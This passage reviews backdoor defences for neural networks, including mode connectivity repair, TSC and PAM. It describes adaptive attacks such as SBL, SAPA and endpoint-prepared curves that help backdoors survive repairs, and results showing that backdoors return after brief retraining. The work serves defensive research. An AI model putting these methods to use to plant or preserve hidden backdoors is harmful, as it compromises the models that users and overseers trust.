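| SimCLR, ImageNet | Objects (STL10) | 94.9% | 87.0% | 3.1% |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 72.6% | 66.4% | 3.6% |
| CLIP with a classifier | Objects (STL10) | 97.1% | 94.2% | 0.7% |
| CLIP with a classifier | German traffic signs | 82.4% | 72.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Objects (STL10) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 0.9% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
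| CLIP, zero-shot | Objects (VOC 2007) | 71.2% | 75.1% | 1.5% |

On SimCLR encoders, TSC worked in cases where MCR had failed, such as on images of house numbers. It was about as good as SSL-Cleanse, the specialised defence. In the six BadEncoder tests, SSL-Cleanse left a lower ASR in five, while TSC kept higher accuracy in four. Against CTRL, the attack with an invisible trigger, TSC left an ASR of at most 7.4%.

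TSC removed the backdoor from CLIP in all ten tests, leaving an ASR of at most 5.3%, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28 points. Peng and colleagues suspect that CLIP forgot features missing from the repair images, which came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Accuracy rose on VOC 2007, whose photographs resemble those in MS-COCO.

Clean training alone is a weaker explanation for the CLIP result, because about eight updates per curve at a learning rate of 0.0001 can hardly have moved the control point. MCR's equally short training left the backdoor almost untouched. Mixing in weights from the permuted copy may therefore have caused much of the damage to the backdoor, which may have been more fragile than CLIP's ordinary abilities.

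### The cost of six curves

Three rounds of TSC train six curves for a total of 1,200 epochs. With 5% of the training data, that is as many images as 60 passes through the full training set, compared with the equivalent of five passes for fine-pruning. Peng and colleagues originally trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes. If an epoch of curve training takes up to 50% longer than an ordinary one, as Garipov and colleagues found, the repair could take almost as much computation as the original training.

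Peng and colleagues don't report running times. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that few report them, even though a long running time can make a defence impractical.

The extra training also complicates the comparison with MCR, which used only one 200-epoch curve. Peng and colleagues did not test MCR with six curves, or with three rounds that each start from the previous result. The SSBA loss plots described earlier are good evidence that the permuted endpoint itself matters, but MCR might have closed part of the gap in the final scores with more training.

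TSC's inventors produced all of these results. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences, and Xu, Xu and Zhu tested more than a dozen, but neither group included TSC. Abad and colleagues' results suggest that size could be a problem. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, only one of the defences they tested combined a low ASR with high clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues repaired classifiers with at most a hundred classes.

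They also used only convolutional networks, and realigning a transformer may take more than reordering its neurons. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration of straight low-loss paths between separately trained transformers came in 2025 and relied on a broader set of symmetries. TSC's realignment step may be easier because it matches a network to another that it was made from, but nobody has published a test of this on a transformer.

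## Can an informed attacker defeat the repair, and does it last?

In 2020, an attacker who knew about mode connectivity repair (MCR) and prepared both endpoints against it only shortened the part of the curve where the repair works. The one-model version of MCR was almost useless against later attacks that make a backdoor tolerate small changes in the weights. It is also unclear whether a successful repair lasts. Several other defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to a few per cent, but the backdoor often came back after brief retraining. The researchers who found this did not test MCR.

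### An attacker who prepares the endpoints

Zhao and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that the defender will train a curve and which loss the defender will use, but can't tamper with the clean set. On CIFAR-10, they trained two VGG networks and a curve between them on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints along with the curve. The attack worked all along this curve. The attacker releases only the two endpoints.

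The defender's new curve, trained on clean data, was free of the backdoor from about t = 0.25 to t = 0.75, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 for ordinary endpoints. The attack probably fails in the middle because the defender trains a new control point, and nothing in clean training steers that point toward the attacker's curve. The attacker has more influence near the ends because the endpoints make up 82% of the network at t = 0.1 and 62.5% at t = 0.25.

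The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for three ways of dealing with these endpoints.

| Clean images | Curve (t = 0.27) | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 90% / 3.8% | 88% / 4.1% | 58% / 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 87% / 2.9% | 84% / 4.6% | 48% / 0.5% |
| 500 | 83% / 3.6% | 82% / 4.4% | 36% / 0.9% |
| 250 | 81% / 4.2% | 80% / 3.9% | 28% / 1.7% |
| 50 | 75% / 5.6% | 69% / 5.9% | 20% / 1.9% |

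The curve's advantage over fine-tuning is small. With 2,500 images, its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher and its ASR is 0.3 points lower, an ASR difference of 15 images in 5,000. With 250 images, fine-tuning has the lower ASR. The gap is sizeable only with 50 images, where it is 6 points in accuracy.

Plain fine-tuning also defeated this attack, so the curve's success mostly reflects the attack's weakness. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on VGG networks for CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning had already removed the ordinary backdoor about as well as the curve did. The SVHN networks, whose backdoors often survived fine-tuning, would have been a harder test.

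Some of the attack's effect may also have remained after the repair. With 2,500 clean images, the ASR was 3.8%, whereas ordinary errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would give about 1.1%. With smaller clean sets, the ASR was still about twice what evenly spread errors would give.

### Backdoors that tolerate small changes

A more general strategy is to surround the released network with other backdoored networks, so that a short move in any direction leads to another one. The relevant quantity is sharpness, which He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, define as the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the weights w:

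sharpness = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w)

If L is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, low sharpness, also called flatness, means that every nearby network still has the backdoor.

SAPA, an attack by He and colleagues, was designed for a different problem. An attacker who only poisons data can't control how the victim trains, and different training runs end at different weights. SAPA therefore chooses poisoned images that work even for the least favourable network near the one the attacker expects. Such a backdoor should also survive the small changes made by a repair.

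*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) presents SBL, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. It assumes that the attacker trains the network. The attacker first looks for a flat backdoored region of the loss surface, then simulates the defender's fine-tuning by continuing to train on clean data while discouraging the weights from moving far.

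Pham and colleagues measured loss and ASR along the straight line between the weights of a backdoored residual network and those of its fine-tuned copy. With an ordinary BadNets backdoor, the loss on triggered images rose along the line and the ASR fell nearly to zero. With SBL, both stayed almost constant. The gradients during fine-tuning also remained small, so training on clean images did little to move the weights from their starting point.

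### Why flatness hurts a short move

A simple model shows why one-model MCR should suffer more than fine-tuning. Suppose that the loss on triggered images at distance r from the backdoored network is

½ · h · r²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. While this loss is below about 0.69, the network gives the attacker's label a probability above one half, so the attack succeeds.

Suppose also that fine-tuning moves the network a distance of 1 and that the curve to the fine-tuned copy stays straight. The network at t = 0.4 has then moved only 0.4 units, so its loss on triggered images is 0.08h, compared with 0.5h for the copy. The copy's loss exceeds 0.69 if h is above 1.4, but the loss at t = 0.4 exceeds 0.69 only if h is above 8.7.

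An attacker who reduces h from 20 to 5 therefore keeps the backdoor working at t = 0.4, though fine-tuning could still remove it. Reducing h to 1 protects the backdoor from both the curve repair and fine-tuning. Bending the curve could move the network further, but training would bend it only slightly because the endpoint is nearby and the clean gradients are small.

Peng and colleagues included both attacks in their 2025 comparison. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after MCR, its successor Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC) and three of the other repairs.

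| Attack | Poisoning rate | No repair | MCR | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBL, BadNets trigger | 10% | 95.1% | 71.0% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| SBL, BadNets trigger | 5% | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 60.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| SBL, BadNets trigger | 1% | 88.6% | 86.1% | 31.8% | 59.6% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| SBL, blended trigger | 5% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 79.7% | 77.9% | 11.5% | 8.9% |
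| SAPA | 5% | 100% | 100% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| SAPA | 1% | 99.97% | 100% | 92.2% | 79.8% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| SAPA | 0.5% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% |

The BadNets rows give the best evidence that the training procedure matters. MCR reduced the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor to 7.62% at 5% poisoning. When the backdoor was trained with SBL, MCR lowered the ASR only from 93.48% to 91.82%. The gap was also large at the other two poisoning rates.

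Flatness may not be the whole reason, because SBL also simulates fine-tuning. A backdoor also doesn't need flatness to survive MCR. The ordinary blended trigger had an ASR of 99% after the repair even without SBL, so SBL could barely raise it.

A network can change considerably without losing such a backdoor. In one ImageNet100 experiment, SBL with a blended trigger at 0.5% poisoning left the network with a clean accuracy of only 72.5%. MCR raised this to 82.5% but reduced the ASR only from 97.6% to 92.6%.

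These tests all started from one model. Two networks trained separately with SBL might still have a loss barrier between them, since the loss can be flat near each endpoint and still rise in between. The original two-model repair could therefore do better.

### An attack designed for the successor

TSC connects a network to a distant copy of itself, so a small flat region should give the backdoor less protection. In all nine CIFAR-10 tests with SBL and SAPA, the attack success rate (ASR) after TSC was below 9%.

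Peng and colleagues also designed an attack against TSC, similar to the 2020 attack on MCR. The attacker trains a backdoored curve between the network and a permuted copy, adjusting both endpoints along with the curve, and then releases one of the endpoints. They applied the attack to eight kinds of backdoor on two image datasets and to six encoders trained without labels.

| Setting | Tests | ASR before repair | ASR after TSC |
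|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% poisoning | 8 | 87.3% to 99.2% | 1.6% to 7.3% |
| ImageNet100, 1% poisoning | 8 | 42.7% to 99.7% | 0.2% to 9.6% |
| Encoders trained with SimCLR | 6 | 98.7% to 99.9% | 1.9% to 6.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 6 points on ImageNet100, similar to the drop when TSC removes ordinary backdoors.

Loss plots for the BadNets version show that the attacker created a low-loss path for triggered images, but the defender's curve took another route. Peng and colleagues say this happens because the defender trains only on clean images, and because more than one reordering can be the worst match, so the defender may choose a different permuted copy from the attacker's.

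Knowing about the defence seems to have helped the attacker very little, so this attack is a weak test of TSC. On CIFAR-10, the informed attack's ASR after TSC was higher than that of the ordinary version of the same backdoor in four cases and lower in four. With the blended trigger, it was 7.3%, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary version.

The attack also prepares for only the first of the six curves that TSC trains. TSC's inventors designed the attack themselves, and the result rules out only one obvious countermeasure. An independent team trying hard to break TSC might find a better one.

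### The backdoor can return

Users often train a repaired network further to adapt it to their own task. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* tests the effect of including a few poisoned images in that training. The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10, with four kinds of backdoor planted by poisoning 5% of the training images. After each repair, the researchers retrained the network for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

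The experiment included two controls. One was a network that never had a backdoor, to check that so few poisoned images can't create one. The other was "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. No real defender could do this, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

Each cell gives the ASR before and after retraining. FST is a fine-tuning method, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

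| Repair | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
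| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

The five practical repairs all looked successful at first, but the backdoor came back in every case. The clean network learned very little of the backdoor from the same retraining, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. The backdoor returned less fully in some other networks. In ResNet-50, for example, retraining after I-BAU raised the ASR of BadNets only to 18%.

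Few attackers can retrain a network that somebody else is using, but a user could accidentally revive the backdoor by retraining the network on new images from the source that supplied the original poisoned ones. Another attack leaves the repaired network unchanged and adds a faint pattern to each triggered image, which raised the attack success rate by 66 points on average.

### How far the repair moved the network

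To explain the difference, the researchers mixed each repaired network with the original backdoored one in varying proportions. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the original made up more than 80% of the mixture. After the other repairs, the ASR exceeded 20% when the original made up only a little more than half. These repairs had stopped soon after the backdoor switched off, so a little retraining could reactivate it.

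Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), makes the repair hold for part of the way back. If W₀ is the backdoored network and W the current one, PAM minimises the loss at

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) ÷ ‖W₀ − W‖

PAM moves a distance ρ from W back towards the original network, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update W. It trains on clean images and on images that have a reconstructed trigger but correct labels.

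In the main experiment, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after retraining. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, down from 94.6% before the repair. PAM takes its reconstructed triggers from BTI, whose own repairs failed the same test, so the step back towards the original network probably accounts for much of the improvement. The highest ASRs after retraining were about 14%, for SSBA on ResNet-50 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

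PAM still needs a usable reconstruction of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a larger ρ for two of the four attacks, but a defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. The results changed little once ρ was above 0.3, and the researchers suggest choosing ρ by setting a minimum clean accuracy.

The path explanation is a reason to worry about MCR. A one-model repair at t = 0.4 includes only part of a fine-tuning update, so it may stay even closer to the backdoored network than fine-tuning does. A two-model repair at t = 0.1 still puts 81% of the weight on w1. The curve's control point may be far enough from w1 to compensate, but a defender who expects further training has a reason to choose a point nearer the middle of the curve.

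### What the attack success rate misses

The ASR measures how often one particular trigger produces one particular answer. The earlier test with nine copies of a patch showed that a repaired network can stop responding to a trigger but still respond to a stronger version of it. The answer can also change. If a backdoor in a language model produces a fixed refusal and the test looks for that exact sentence, a refusal in slightly different words counts as a successful repair.

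Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside repaired networks instead. They identified the neurons most affected by the trigger in the backdoored network. For each layer, they then measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images in the backdoored network and in the repaired one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over layers of

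(S_repaired − S_clean) ÷ (S_backdoored − S_clean)

where each S is a network's similarity to the backdoored network. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network itself and 0 for a clean one. It stayed high after several defences that had brought the ASR close to zero.

A high similarity coefficient doesn't prove that the backdoor is usable. A repaired network inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, while a separately trained clean network may use the same neurons for something else. Some of the similarity may therefore come from these inherited weights.

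Zhu and colleagues supported their interpretation by using slightly changed versions of the original triggers to reactivate backdoors in repaired image classifiers and in CLIP. In one version of the attack, the attacker could only send images to the repaired network and read its scores. But small, carefully chosen changes can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. During the development of PAM, the first added patterns also worked on a clean network, and the researchers had to penalise that effect.

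For MCR, the retraining test would be more informative than another table of ASRs. It would need networks from several positions on both one-model and two-model curves, with a clean network as a control. If the backdoor returned quickly near w1 but not near the midpoint, following the usual advice to stay close to an endpoint to preserve clean accuracy would also make the backdoor easier to restore.
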